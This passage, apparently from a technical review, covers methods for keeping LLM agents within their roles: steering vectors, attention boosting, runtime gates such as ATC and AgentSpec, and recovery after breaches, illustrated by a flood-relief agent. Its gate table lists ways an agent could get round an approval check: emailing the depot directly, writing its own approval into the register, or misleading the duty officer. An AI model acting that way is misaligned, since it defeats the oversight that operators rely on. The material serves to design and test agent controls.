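where L_k(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark k. For example, if accuracy on the worst-affected benchmark changes by −1.2 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 0.2, the strength satisfies a budget of 3 points but not one of 1 point.

Raj applied this to four models and seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, steering both towards and away from each behaviour, for a total of 56 cases. Raj chose a layer and a strength for each case, then tested those settings unchanged on new data.

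| Permitted loss | Cases with a usable strength | Cases that passed on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (76.8%) |

With a budget of 1 point, the change in behaviour held up in 23 of the 24 cases, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Some of these failures may be statistical noise, because a 1-point margin is hard to confirm with about 1,500 questions. Even so, Lu and colleagues' capping results need a similar check on new data, because they come from the same tests that guided the choice of settings.

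The budget protected only its three benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science questions and common sense. Raj then tried the strengths chosen for the 3-point budget on two other tests. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 6.63%. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is a better guide than any single result. An agent that adds up truckloads and driving times could easily lose more from this drop in accuracy than it gains from keeping to its role.

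Steering that controlled multiple-choice answers did not always control open-ended replies either. It worked as intended in both directions for sycophancy, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both slightly raised the hallucination score. When steered, Llama 3.1 also sometimes failed to finish its reply within a limit of 4,096 tokens, which could delay an agent's mission.

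The behaviours Raj studied were general traits, and nobody has shown that role vectors cause equally large losses. Yang and colleagues found that their agents produced better software, but a role vector could still weaken an ability that ChatDev's tasks don't use. Operators should therefore test the skills their own mission needs.

Most of the results on roles also come from small open-weight models. Yang, Song, Jeong and their colleagues worked mainly with models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The studies of the Assistant Axis and selective steering went up to 70 billion, still much smaller than the strongest models of late 2026. Larger models may overstep less, which would leave less for steering to correct. In Yang and colleagues' tests without steering, the rate of overstepping fell as model size increased, but it was still 35.8% for Qwen2.5-14B. Only the developers of the strongest proprietary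 models can test whether the same vectors exist in them and how strongly the vectors can be applied.

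## Strengthening the effect of the instructions inside the model

A steering vector adds a direction that researchers prepared beforehand. Some methods instead amplify the change that the written role already makes to the model's activations. Most of them act on attention, because the system prompt can influence the tokens the model is writing only through attention.

### Split-softmax

Li and colleagues, who measured instruction drift in 2024, proposed split-softmax as a remedy. In each attention head, let π be the system prompt's share of the attention, which is the sum of the weights aⱼ on its tokens. Split-softmax raises this share to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, by rescaling two groups of weights:

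aⱼ′ = (π^k / π) aⱼ for tokens in the system prompt,

aⱼ′ = ((1 − π^k) / (1 − π)) aⱼ for all other tokens.

The prompt's weights now sum to π^k instead of π, and the other weights sum to 1 − π^k instead of 1 − π, so the total is still 1.

If π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the new share is √0.04 = 0.20. The software multiplies each prompt token's weight by 0.20/0.04 = 5 and every other weight by 0.80/0.96, or about 0.83. Setting k to 1 changes nothing, while setting it to 0 raises the prompt's share to 1 and reduces every other weight to 0. The flood agent could then read its rules but not the request from shelter 5.

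Split-softmax slows dilution but doesn't stop it. If the original share, π, falls by three-quarters during the mission, from 0.04 to 0.01, the boosted share falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10.

Split-softmax increases the attention weights of all system prompt tokens by the same factor. If the prompt contains both the approval rule and the goal of supplying six shelters, the method may help when the conversation has drawn attention away from the rule, but it gives the rule no advantage over the goal. To give the rule that advantage, an operator would have to boost only the rule's tokens.

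Li and colleagues tested split-softmax on LLaMA-2-70B with 20 pairings of system prompts. They measured how well the model kept to its instruction over 16 turns, and partway through they asked it questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Stronger settings kept the model closer to its instruction but lowered its MMLU score. For a given loss on MMLU, split-softmax worked at least as well as repeating the system prompt before some of the user's messages. It also worked at least as well as classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two predictions.

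The methods' ranking changed during the conversation, however. At similar drops in MMLU score, classifier-free guidance worked very well in the first round but then became less effective. Split-softmax did better than repetition early on but worse in later turns. This slightly favours repetition for long missions, although repetition uses up context and 16 turns are too few to settle the matter.

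### How much to boost

Later methods choose the size of the boost differently. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add a constant B to the attention score of every instruction token, which multiplies its weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. They call this InstABoost. SpotLight, an earlier method, computes a new bonus for each token the model writes, to keep the instructions' share near a target. Applying the three formulas to one attention head gives these shares:

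| Method | Share when it would otherwise be 4% | Share when it would otherwise be 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Split-softmax, k = 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| InstABoost, e^B = 6 | 20% | 6% |
| SpotLight, target 20% | 17% | 17% |

SpotLight's share hardly falls as the context grows, which looks ideal for a long mission. But the agent also needs the rest of its context. Guardieiro and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in which instructions and other text supply competing rules. If m instruction rules and c competing rules apply at some step, then boosting raises the influence that the competing text needs to override the instructions by a factor of roughly

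(m e^B + c) / (m + c).

With one instruction rule, four competing rules and e^B = 6, the factor is 10/5 = 2. The boost also weakens harmless text that the model needs for its task, and too large a boost stops that text from having any effect. Across 15 tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B, InstABoost matched or outperformed the other methods tested.

### Rejecting steering that distorts the output

Kang and Kim (2026) showed in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* that too large a boost can make a model much worse at its task. They gave Llama-3.1-8B mathematics problems with instructions on how to format the answer. Without steering, the model followed the format in 79.2% of cases and solved 82.7% of the problems. With SpotLight at its recommended setting, it followed the format in 98.8% of cases but solved only 38.0% of the problems. Tuning SpotLight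 brought the share of solved problems back up to 78.7%.

Their own method, DIRECTER, decides token by token whether to steer:

1. Before the model starts its reply, the software ranks the layers by how much steering each one disturbs the model's attention.
2. For each new token, the model first computes its ordinary probabilities. If the second most likely token has less than half the probability of the first, the software doesn't steer.
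3. Otherwise, the software multiplies the keys of the instruction tokens by 100 in every layer, and the model predicts again. The software accepts the new prediction if its top token had at least half the probability of the original favourite before steering.
4. If the new prediction fails that test, the software stops steering the less influential half of the layers and tries again. If no version passes, it uses the ordinary prediction.

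With DIRECTER, the model followed the format in 99.1% of cases and solved 86.9% of the problems. Its average score across three benchmarks rose from 70.0 to 76.5. It generated text about 16% more slowly than without steering, but more than twice as fast as with SpotLight. Part of the benefit may not come from the instructions, because boosting random tokens in the prompt also raised accuracy on one benchmark, from 77.5% to 79.2%, compared with 81.8% for DIRECTER.

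DIRECTER's safeguard also limits what it can correct. Suppose the flood agent's next word will decide whether convoy 14 leaves. If the model gives "dispatch" a probability of 0.5 and "hold" 0.3, DIRECTER can change the outcome. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.05, it doesn't intervene. DIRECTER can therefore help when the model is uncertain, but not when it strongly favors a word that would break the rule.

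### Editing keys to work with fast attention code

Split-softmax rescales attention weights after the model has computed them. Methods like this don't work with FlashAttention, which modern systems often use, because it computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. DIRECTER avoids the problem by changing keys instead, as does SEKA, the method in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026).

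To prepare SEKA, the researchers paired the same passage with a relevant question and with an irrelevant one. In some attention heads, the keys of the passage's words shifted in a consistent direction when the question was relevant. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to build a matrix P that keeps only the part of a key lying along such directions. In its basic form, the edit to a highlighted token's key is

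k′ = k + gPk,

where g sets the strength. Suppose P keeps the first of two numbers, k is (2, 1), the query q is (1, 1) and g is 0.5. The new key is (3, 1), and q·k rises from 3 to 4. The full method combines two such matrices and applies them only in heads where relevance clearly changes the keys.

In one test, the prompt gave an old fact followed by a highlighted new one. Qwen3-8B's score for using the new fact rose from 39.0 to 99.1 with SEKA and to 92.7 with PASTA, an older method that, in selected heads, reduces attention to everything outside the highlighted text. On samples averaging 4,362 tokens, SEKA added 0.03 seconds to a 0.55-second run, while PASTA added 1.03 seconds and nearly doubled memory use. AdaSEKA, a variant that adapts P to each prompt, added 0.27 seconds. One version of *PRISM-Δ*, a follow-up method, edits values as well as keys.

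Highlighting selected parts of a text works better than highlighting all of it. Models often overlook facts in the middle of a long context. Qwen3 models given 30 passages found answers in the middle much more often when about 20 of the middle passages were highlighted. Highlighting all 30 could make the models slightly worse at finding those answers than no highlighting at all. An operator should therefore highlight only selected text, such as the flood agent's approval rule.

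### KV-cache contamination

Steering a model by changing its activations can have a delayed effect when the software keeps a KV cache. If steering changes a token's activation at layer 18, the later layers compute that token's keys and values from the changed activation, and these are stored in the cache. The next token is computed using these altered entries and is also steered itself. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* describes how such small changes can compound across layers and tokens until the model is oversteered, a problem called KV-cache contamination.

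A simple calculation shows how a safe strength in turn 1 can become excessive later. Suppose steering shifts the model's state by s in each turn, and each turn also inherits a fraction r of the previous turn's total shift. The shift after n turns is

s(1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)) = s(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r).

If s is 1 and r is 0.8, the shift is 1 in the first turn, 1.8 in the second and 2.44 in the third, and it approaches 5 over later turns. If r were 1 or more, the shift would grow without limit. Real models are not this regular, but the example shows why an operator can't choose a strength by testing single replies.

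In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations with a persistent cache and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept.

| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Activation Addition | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT, which transforms activations in several layers | 52% | 37% |
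| System prompt only | 91% | 71% |
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93% | 80% |

With Contrastive Activation Addition, the model ended up repeating text in loops. The researchers' own method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, first removes directions that other concepts share, such as topic or writing style, from the vector. The share of replies on the concept rose from 95% to 98% with this method, so the decline came from fluency, as one would expect if the steering grew too strong.

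The decline matters to an operator whatever its cause, but the experiment doesn't show that contamination caused it. The experiment didn't compare a persistent cache with one recomputed without steering, and a model that reads its own repetitive replies may keep repeating itself regardless of what the cache contains. The tests also covered only five concepts.

*KV Cache Steering* proposes editing the cache once, after the model has read the prompt, and leaving later tokens alone. Because the edit isn't repeated, it can't accumulate, but its effect might fade over a long mission as the edited entries share attention with a growing number of later tokens.

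### Reproducing the prompt's own effect

Other methods measure what a prompt does inside the model and imitate it. In a single attention head, let m_P be the weighted average of the values of the prompt's tokens, and m_R the same average for the rest of the context. The head's output with the prompt is

π m_P + (1 − π) m_R,

and without it the output would be m_R. The prompt's contribution, or attention delta, is therefore π(m_P − m_R). It shrinks with π as the context grows. In the earlier example, split-softmax raised π from 0.04 to 0.20, which makes the delta five times as large.

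*Prompt-Activation Duality* (Kang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Gated Cropped Attention-Delta steering, which extracts the prompt's contribution to attention, crops it and uses a gate to control it. The gate is part of the model's internal calculation and can't block an action. Changing attention's output still alters the keys and values of later layers, so the method needs testing over many turns with the cache left in place.

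A fixed edit can't always replace a prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) proves that shifting existing tokens by the right vector can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on attention's output for one internal state of the model. The match becomes harder to preserve as that state changes, especially for longer prompts. A vector could therefore replace "answer briefly" more easily than it could replace the flood agent's full role.

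Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured a prompt's effect token by token. They had a model process the same reply with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, while ordinary steering pushes every token equally. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns a different strength for each token:

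h′ = h + α max(0, w·h + b) z,

where z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned numbers. If w·h + b is 0.5, the software adds 0.5αz, and if it is −2, the software adds nothing. The most successful versions on personality traits learned by minimising the difference between their activations and those the prompt produced, using only replies in which the prompt had worked.

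The researchers steered three models towards three undesirable traits, including sycophancy. These are the average trait scores when each method produced text as coherent as prompting did:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant strength, all layers, trained to imitate the prompt | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
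| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token helped greatly when the method acted on one layer. When it acted on all layers, a constant strength did nearly as well once the researchers had trained it to imitate the prompt. Much of the benefit therefore came from that training.

PSR was less reliable on formatting instructions. With Gemma-2-9B, the best version followed 71.9% of them, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary prompt. Some instructions require more than one direction in activation space, and a single vector can't represent a detail that varies, such as the number of sections in a reply. A single vector would have the same problem with the flood agent's approval rule, which depends on which convoy has approval. Combining the prompt with a single-layer version of PSR raised the share of formatting instructions followed to 93.1%.

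When the researchers specified a concept only once, *DIAL*, which steers every token, preserved it over several turns better than prompting did. Combining steering with a prompt preserved it best when they restated the concept in every turn. An operator could use steering to maintain the agent's general manner and text to supply the current facts and rules.

### Protecting retrieval

Steering can also stop a model from finding facts in its context. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, traced this problem in methods that add a vector r to the model's queries. With a strength λ, the attention score of token j changes by

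λ(r·kⱼ)/√d.

Since each token has a different key, steering raises some attention scores more than others, which shifts attention between tokens. In ordinary tasks, fewer than 30 of about 250 tokens received 80% of the attention, and steering often moved attention from these focus tokens to the other, less useful ones.

Preventing all such movement also removed most of the steering's effect, so SKOP blocks only movement from focus tokens to the rest. It finds the main directions in which the keys of the two groups differ and removes those directions from r. Suppose a focus token has the key (0, 2), another token has (2, 2) and r is (3, 1). If we leave out λ and √d, steering raises the focus token's score by 2 and the other's by 8. The keys differ only in their first number, so SKOP changes r to (0, 1). Both scores then rise by 2, so the balance between them stays the same. SKOP makes this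 correction only in the fifth of attention heads where the risk is greatest.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SKOP kept over 95% of the effect of ordinary query steering. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics was 75.2% without steering, 22.5% with ordinary query steering and 66.6% with SKOP. In one case, the model with ordinary query steering stated that the price of a pizza was missing, although the question gave it.

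The researchers then hid facts in texts of up to 16,000 tokens while steering the model to put its replies in quotation marks. At 16,000 tokens, the model retrieved 97.8% of the facts without steering, 72.6% with ordinary query steering and 88.2% with SKOP. SKOP also maintained the formatting better than ordinary steering, at 71.6% against 36.4%. But the test used only one model and one very simple instruction, and SKOP still reduced retrieval by almost ten percentage points. Such a loss could cause the flood agent to overlook a refusal in the approval register.

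### Access and outdated instructions

Like steering vectors, all these methods need access to the model's internals. They also can't amplify a rule that compaction has deleted, so the harness still has to pin the rules in context.

Amplification strengthens mistaken instructions as well as correct ones. Kang and Kim warn that DIRECTER could amplify a model's biases if its instructions are biased. Outdated instructions cause a similar problem. Suppose the system prompt still names the head of operations as the duty officer on day four, while a later message announces that the deputy has taken over. With π = 0.04 and k = 0.5, split-softmax multiplies the weight on the old name by 5 and the weight on the announcement by 0.83, so the old name's weight grows sixfold relative to the announcement's.

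As with reminders, the harness should amplify only text that it keeps current. If it amplifies only a short block containing the role's limits and the approval rule, new facts about roads and shelters can still compete for attention with the rest of the prompt as before. A learned replacement such as PSR is harder to update because a new rule may need new training examples.

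## Checking each message or action before it takes effect

A model can propose a message or action that breaks one of its rules, even when the rules are in its context and receive extra attention. A gate can stop that proposal from taking effect. The gate admits the proposal, rejects it, or returns it with a reason, then checks any revision the agent sends in the same way.

A gate that replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one can also help the agent with its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, Agent-C, which made agents more useful in its developers' tests.

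### Rules and judgements

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) separates rules that code can apply exactly from rules that need a judge. Ray's example is an assistant that sends emails and payments. Code can enforce a daily spending limit by adding up the payments, and it can block all messages once the user revokes the assistant's access. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers needs a judge, usually another model, to decide what counts as personal information.

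A judge can block a harmless proposal or miss a harmful one. A stricter threshold misses fewer harmful proposals but blocks more harmless ones. Suppose the flood agent writes 200 emails, four of which ask somebody to send a helicopter. A judge that wrongly blocks 5% of harmless emails and misses 25% of the requests would stop about ten harmless emails and three of the four requests, so most of the emails it sent to the duty officer for review would be harmless.

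If the rules are exact, operators can also prove properties of the policy before the mission. *Tether* (2026) states in the proof language Lean that a policy can never let the system reach a forbidden state, such as one with secret data in the agent's context. A language model then looks for a proof or a counterexample, and Lean checks any proof the model finds. The proof covers only the policy as written, so it won't show whether the operators forgot to forbid something.

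### Agent Trajectory Control

Many departures from a role break no exact rule. Agent Trajectory Control (*ATC*; Maliha, Pramanik and Jha, November 2026) is meant to catch these by checking each message an agent is about to send to its team. It needs no access to the agent's model.

An encoder first turns the message and its context into a behaviour vector z. Each role has a subspace, a set of vectors that count as that role's work. The researchers build it from a description of the role and examples of good conduct. ATC then measures four signals:

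- Out-of-role deviation is |z − Pz|², where Pz is the part of z inside the agent's own role subspace.
- Leakage is |Qz|², where Qz is the part of z inside the space spanned by all the other roles.
- The speech-act term covers what the message does, such as asserting, verifying or delegating. A classifier gives each act a confidence between 0 and 1, and ATC adds up the confidences for acts the role doesn't permit.
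- The contract term counts the prohibited behaviours in the message and the required behaviours missing from it.

The role-drift energy E is a weighted sum of the four. In a pilot, the researchers labelled turns as stable or drifted and averaged each signal:

| Signal | Weight | Stable turns | Drifted turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-role deviation | 1 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Leakage into other roles | 1 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
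| Speech acts outside the role | 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Contract breaches | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The energies are therefore

E(stable) = 0.18 + 0.11 + 0.5 × 0.07 + 0.75 × 0.05 ≈ 0.36,

E(drifted) = 0.57 + 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.75 × 0.31 ≈ 1.47.

The contract term counts breaches, so an average of 0.31 means at most 31% of the drifted turns breached the contract. A gate that checked only the written contract would have missed most of the drift in this sample.

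To correct a message, ATC computes a target, the vector z′ in the agent's role subspace that minimises

|z′ − z|² + λ|Qz′|².

The first term keeps the target close to the original message, and the second penalises overlap with other roles. The researchers set λ to 0.5.

Suppose each vector had three numbers, one each for road planning, reporting and aircraft tasking. The flood agent's role covers the first two, and the air cell's covers the last two. A message with the vector (0.48, 0.6, 0.64) has a deviation of 0.64² ≈ 0.41 and a leakage of 0.6² + 0.64² ≈ 0.77. The target, (0.48, 0.4, 0), removes the aircraft request and leaves the road planning unchanged, but it also cuts the reporting by a third because the air cell writes reports too.

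Deviation and leakage had a correlation of 0.76 in the pilot, which the researchers take as a sign that agents drift towards other roles. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions, because the aircraft component counts towards both signals.

A model then rewrites the message to fit the target. If the model is accessed through an API, it can't take a vector as input, so the harness asks it to revise the message within its role. In one example, an executor said it would mark a request as approved in the shared memory. In the revised message, it said it would wait for the memory writer to update the record and the verifier to confirm the approval.

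In the published algorithm, ATC scores the revised message again but releases it whatever the score. To protect the approval rule with ATC, an operator would have to add a step that rejects any revision that still breaks the rule.

Maliha and colleagues tested ATC on three benchmarks with teams of ten and twelve agents. The strongest alternative was always a fixed workflow that prescribes the order in which agents communicate. On EntCollabBench, a benchmark of office work with permissions and approvals, the results were as follows, with the fixed workflow's figure first and ATC's second:

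| Team | Tasks completed | Turns judged in role | Mean energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten agents, one model | 68.1%, 74.6% | 82.6%, 91.8% | 0.23, 0.13 |
| Ten agents, five model families | 67.5%, 75.8% | 80.4%, 92.7% | 0.26, 0.12 |
| Twelve agents, at least five families | 66.8%, 76.4% | 78.2%, 93.5% | 0.29, 0.11 |

On the other two benchmarks, ATC's task completion rate was 5.4 to 9.6 percentage points higher than the fixed workflow's. Each figure is an average of three runs, reported without a margin of error.

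The fall in energy is weak evidence because ATC is designed to reduce energy. The energy figures are also hard to reconcile with the pilot. In the twelve-agent team with role prompts alone, a judge model classified about a third of the turns as out of role, yet the mean energy was 0.41. If those turns had resembled the pilot's drifted turns, the mean would have been about 0.72.

Task completion is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on ATC's own scores. But ATC rewrites every message, even those that haven't drifted, and a second draft may improve a message for reasons unrelated to roles. The researchers didn't compare ATC with a plain request to revise. They did test a version that rewrites only messages whose energy exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, this version rewrote 24.7% of messages and the twelve-agent team completed 71.3% of tasks, about halfway between the fixed workflow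 and full ATC.

Rewriting can also remove something useful. Maliha and colleagues audited turns where roles legitimately overlapped and found harmful corrections in 5.6% of cases with λ at 0.5 and 18.4% with λ at 2. Episodes averaged only about 15 model calls with ATC, so the study can't show how these losses would add up over 300 turns.

### Rules made of a trigger, a check and a response

For rules that code can apply exactly, developers have designed small languages that operators can read. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, build each rule from an event that triggers it, one or more conditions to check, and a response. Their example asks the user to confirm a transfer if the recipient isn't a family member. The flood agent's approval rule could be:

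```
rule @convoy_approval
trigger dispatch_convoy
check !approved_in_register
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent calls the dispatch tool, the software looks up the convoy in the register. If it finds no approval, it sends the model the rule that the call would break and a request for a different action.

AgentSpec's three other responses are asking a person, running a preset action, and stopping. Stopping ends the agent's whole task, which suits a robot about to pour water on a laptop but not a relief mission with five other convoys to plan. Asking the duty officer would also work if the answer goes into the register.

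In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. Without them, the robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the rules would probably catch fewer unforeseen hazards.

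In a second test, a coding agent received risky instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 run because they were harmless. About one in six flags was therefore unnecessary, even though the instructions were risky.

Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for the household robot rarely flagged anything safe (95.56% precision) but missed almost three in ten hazards (70.96% recall). An operator who has a model draft the rules should therefore look mainly for missing rules.

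### Turning feedback into guards

An agent's own mistakes can show which rules are missing. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, released a method in November 2026 that turns such feedback into executable guards:

1. A model reads logs of failed and successful runs and fills in a form. It picks one of six kinds of rule, such as "do A once before B", and adds the details and a message for the agent to read when the rule blocks it.
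2. A fixed compiler turns the form into a guard, a piece of ordinary code that admits or rejects each action.
3. The software replays old logs through the guard. It accepts the guard if it would have blocked something in at least 30% of the failed runs, while blocking few useful actions.
4. If the guard fails this test, the model sees examples of what it wrongly blocked or missed, and tries again. It has up to three rounds.

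The replay needs no further calls to the model, because the guard always makes the same decision on a given logged action. If the flood agent's guard looked up the wrong field in the register, a replay of earlier missions would show it blocking approved convoys.

However, old logs can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. Ray proves that when refusals change an agent's later proposals, scores from ungated runs may not predict how well the gate will work.

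Zhao and colleagues compared each guard with the same rule written in the prompt. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, one rule was to select the thermometer before the object being tested, since the wrong order could end the task at once. Agents broke such rules in 70% of runs, whether or not the prompt included them. With the guards, agents never broke them, and their average score rose by about 10 points out of 100. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the violation rate was 40% without the rules, 39% with the rules in the prompt and 1% with the guards, which also raised the score by 8 points. The higher scores are stronger evidence that the guards helped than the lower violation rates, because the researchers used the same guards to detect violations, which almost guaranteed a rate near zero.

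When a guard blocked an action, the agent immediately saw the rule and had two more attempts. It proposed a permitted action within those attempts in only 35.1% of cases on ScienceWorld, compared with 88.1% on WebShop. Even a perfectly timed reminder may therefore fail, so an important rule needs a guard that continues to block prohibited actions however many times the agent tries.

The method produced guards for only 10 of ScienceWorld's 30 task types. Accumulating guards can also restrict the agent too much. When the researchers combined about 33 rules with overlapping scopes, the share of actions blocked rose from 35% to 51%.

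Badly chosen rules can be worse than none. In the same study, agents under AgentSpec with model-written rules completed 33.6% of household tasks and none of the shopping tasks, while a simple agent without a gate completed 79.9% of the household tasks and 18% of the shopping tasks. Zhao and colleagues set up this version of AgentSpec, a competing method, themselves, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

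### Why refusal cannot produce a required act

A gate that can only refuse messages or actions cannot help when the agent fails to do something it should, because there is nothing to refuse. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved a general form of this limit. A monitor that can only watch a system and stop it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A run that breaks a safety property does so by some definite step, and nothing later in the run can repair the violation.

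"No convoy leaves without approval" is a safety property, because once an unapproved convoy has left, the rule stays broken. "Every shelter eventually receives supplies" is not a safety property, because however long the agent has done nothing, it might still make the delivery, so a monitor can never detect a violation. A gate could satisfy the approval rule by refusing every convoy, but then the shelters would receive nothing.

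Adding a deadline turns the second rule into a safety property but doesn't make it enforceable. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012) consider the rule that a delivery must follow each request within three units of time. After three units without a delivery, the rule hasn't been broken yet, so the monitor has no grounds to intervene. The next clock tick, which the monitor can't prevent, breaks the rule.

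The same problem affects the flood agent's rule to supply all six shelters or report a shortfall by the deadline, because a gate can't make the agent send the report.

One remedy is to make the required act a precondition for something else the agent tries to do. *VIGIL* (2026) does this for some duties, so that an agent can't release a document, for example, until it has met an obligation. AgentSpec can run a check when the agent tries to finish, so the flood agent's operators could keep the mission open until the report exists. The check won't run if the agent never tries to finish.

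Another method is to check the plan before the agent carries it out. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve an incident ticket or pass it to a response team before finishing. If the plan contains neither step, the agent can make a new plan before acting on the old one. But a plan for a five-day mission will change many times, and each version needs a new check.

The harness can also perform the act itself. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can insert actions as well as block them. In one example, cable car passengers must show a ticket. If a passenger boards without showing one, the monitor inserts the missing action. Showing a ticket twice is allowed, so the insertion does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket later.

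This approach suits a shortfall report well because, at the deadline, ordinary code can compare the delivery records with the list of shelters and send the duty officer the difference, and a duplicate report would do little harm. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't insert an action it is unable to produce, such as one that needs a secret password. Similarly, the harness can't deliver the insulin.

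### A gate on the approval rule

For the approval rule, the gate should read the register itself and check the particular convoy each time. It should ignore any claim in the agent's message that the officer has approved. It should also refuse if the register is offline, because the doctrine puts approval ahead of every deadline. This is what it would catch and miss:

| Breach | Result |
|---|---|
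| The agent dispatches convoy 14 with no approval | Caught |
| It relies on the approval of convoy 13 | Caught, because the check is for each convoy |
| The officer withdraws approval before the agent calls the dispatch tool | Caught |
| The officer withdraws approval after the call but before the truck leaves | Missed, unless there is a second check at the depot's exit |
| The agent loads food onto a convoy approved for insulin | Missed, unless the gate compares the load with the approval |
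| It emails the depot and asks the staff to release the truck | Missed, unless the depot also checks the register |
| It enters an approval in the register itself | Missed, unless only the officer can write approvals |
| It gets approval by giving the officer a false reason | Missed |
| It never asks for approval, and shelter 5 waits | Missed, because there is no call to refuse |

In the examples of the email and the forged approval, the rule is correct but the system around it fails. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) found the same two weaknesses in its own gate. Some actions had the forbidden effect by a route the gate didn't check, and a forged authorisation could release the agent from an obligation. The gate worked well in ordinary simulated missions, where most episodes with a refused action still reached a permitted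 outcome.

Operators can fix both weaknesses by making the register the only way to open the depot's exit and giving the agent read-only access to it. The false reason is harder to deal with because the officer has to judge it. The harness could help by showing the officer the stock and shelter records alongside the agent's request.

### When an action has already changed the world

If the gate misses a breach, the breach takes effect and the operators have to repair the damage. In *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) classify such cases by what the agent did and whether the cause remains.

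If the agent has only read things and a temporary error caused its mistake, the harness can delete the messages since that error and let the agent try again. If the cause is still there, such as a misleading document in the inbox, the agent also needs a note about it, or it may repeat the mistake. If the agent sent, changed or deleted something, deleting its messages doesn't undo the action.

Their method starts from a step at which some other detector suspects drift, and uses a small trained model to work backwards:

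1. The model decides whether the step served the assigned task.
2. If it didn't, the model lists the changes the agent made in that step, ignoring failed attempts.
3. The model looks up the documentation of the tools involved and sorts the changes into those the agent could reverse and those it couldn't.
4. It moves to the previous step, and stops after several steps in a row that served the task.
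5. It either returns the agent to a point before the drift or sends a person a report of what happened.

The search doesn't end at a single good step, because an agent that has drifted may still briefly do something useful. At present, the method returns the agent to an earlier point only if the agent changed nothing outside its own context. Any outside change, even one the agent could reverse, is referred to a person. El Hamraoui and colleagues leave automatic reversal to future work.

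Suppose the flood agent has emailed the depot and convoy 14 has left without approval. For the first hour, a radio call can bring the truck back and partly reverse the breach. Once shelter 5 has used the insulin, the breach can't be reversed, and recalling the truck would only waste fuel. The duty officer has to decide whether to recall the truck, and may well let the delivery continue.

Whatever the officer decides, the harness has to keep a record that convoy 14 has left the depot. If it restored the agent's context to the turn before the email, the context would no longer include the departure. The agent might then request approval for a second load of insulin for shelter 5, and even a strict gate would let that convoy leave once the officer approved it.

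## How much constraint an agent can bear and still adapt

Suppose a bridge collapses on day four of the flood mission and cuts the main road to shelter 5. Convoy 14 is waiting at the depot with insulin for that shelter, and its route over the bridge is listed as approved in the register. The agent has to change its plan quickly without giving up its rules. The deputy head, who is now the duty officer, may have to change the goal.

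| Part of the assignment | After the collapse | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| Routes, loads and timetable | The agent looks for a detour and reorders the deliveries | The agent |
| Approval for each convoy | The rule holds, and convoy 14 needs a new approval because its approved route no longer exists | The duty officer |
| Medicine before food | The rule holds, but food can leave for other shelters while no road can carry the insulin | The agent applies it; the duty officer may change it |
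| No aircraft bookings | The rule holds, and the agent reports that road delivery may be impossible | The duty officer |
| Six shelters in five days | The goal may be out of reach, and the agent reports this | The duty officer |

An agent with too little constraint may treat the emergency as permission to book a helicopter, or send convoy 14 down an unapproved road. If constrained too tightly, it may keep planning deliveries over the bridge, or hold every convoy because one approval has lapsed. What a control method holds fixed, and how firmly, determines whether it can prevent the first kind of failure without causing the second.

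### Showing, directing or enforcing the state of a task

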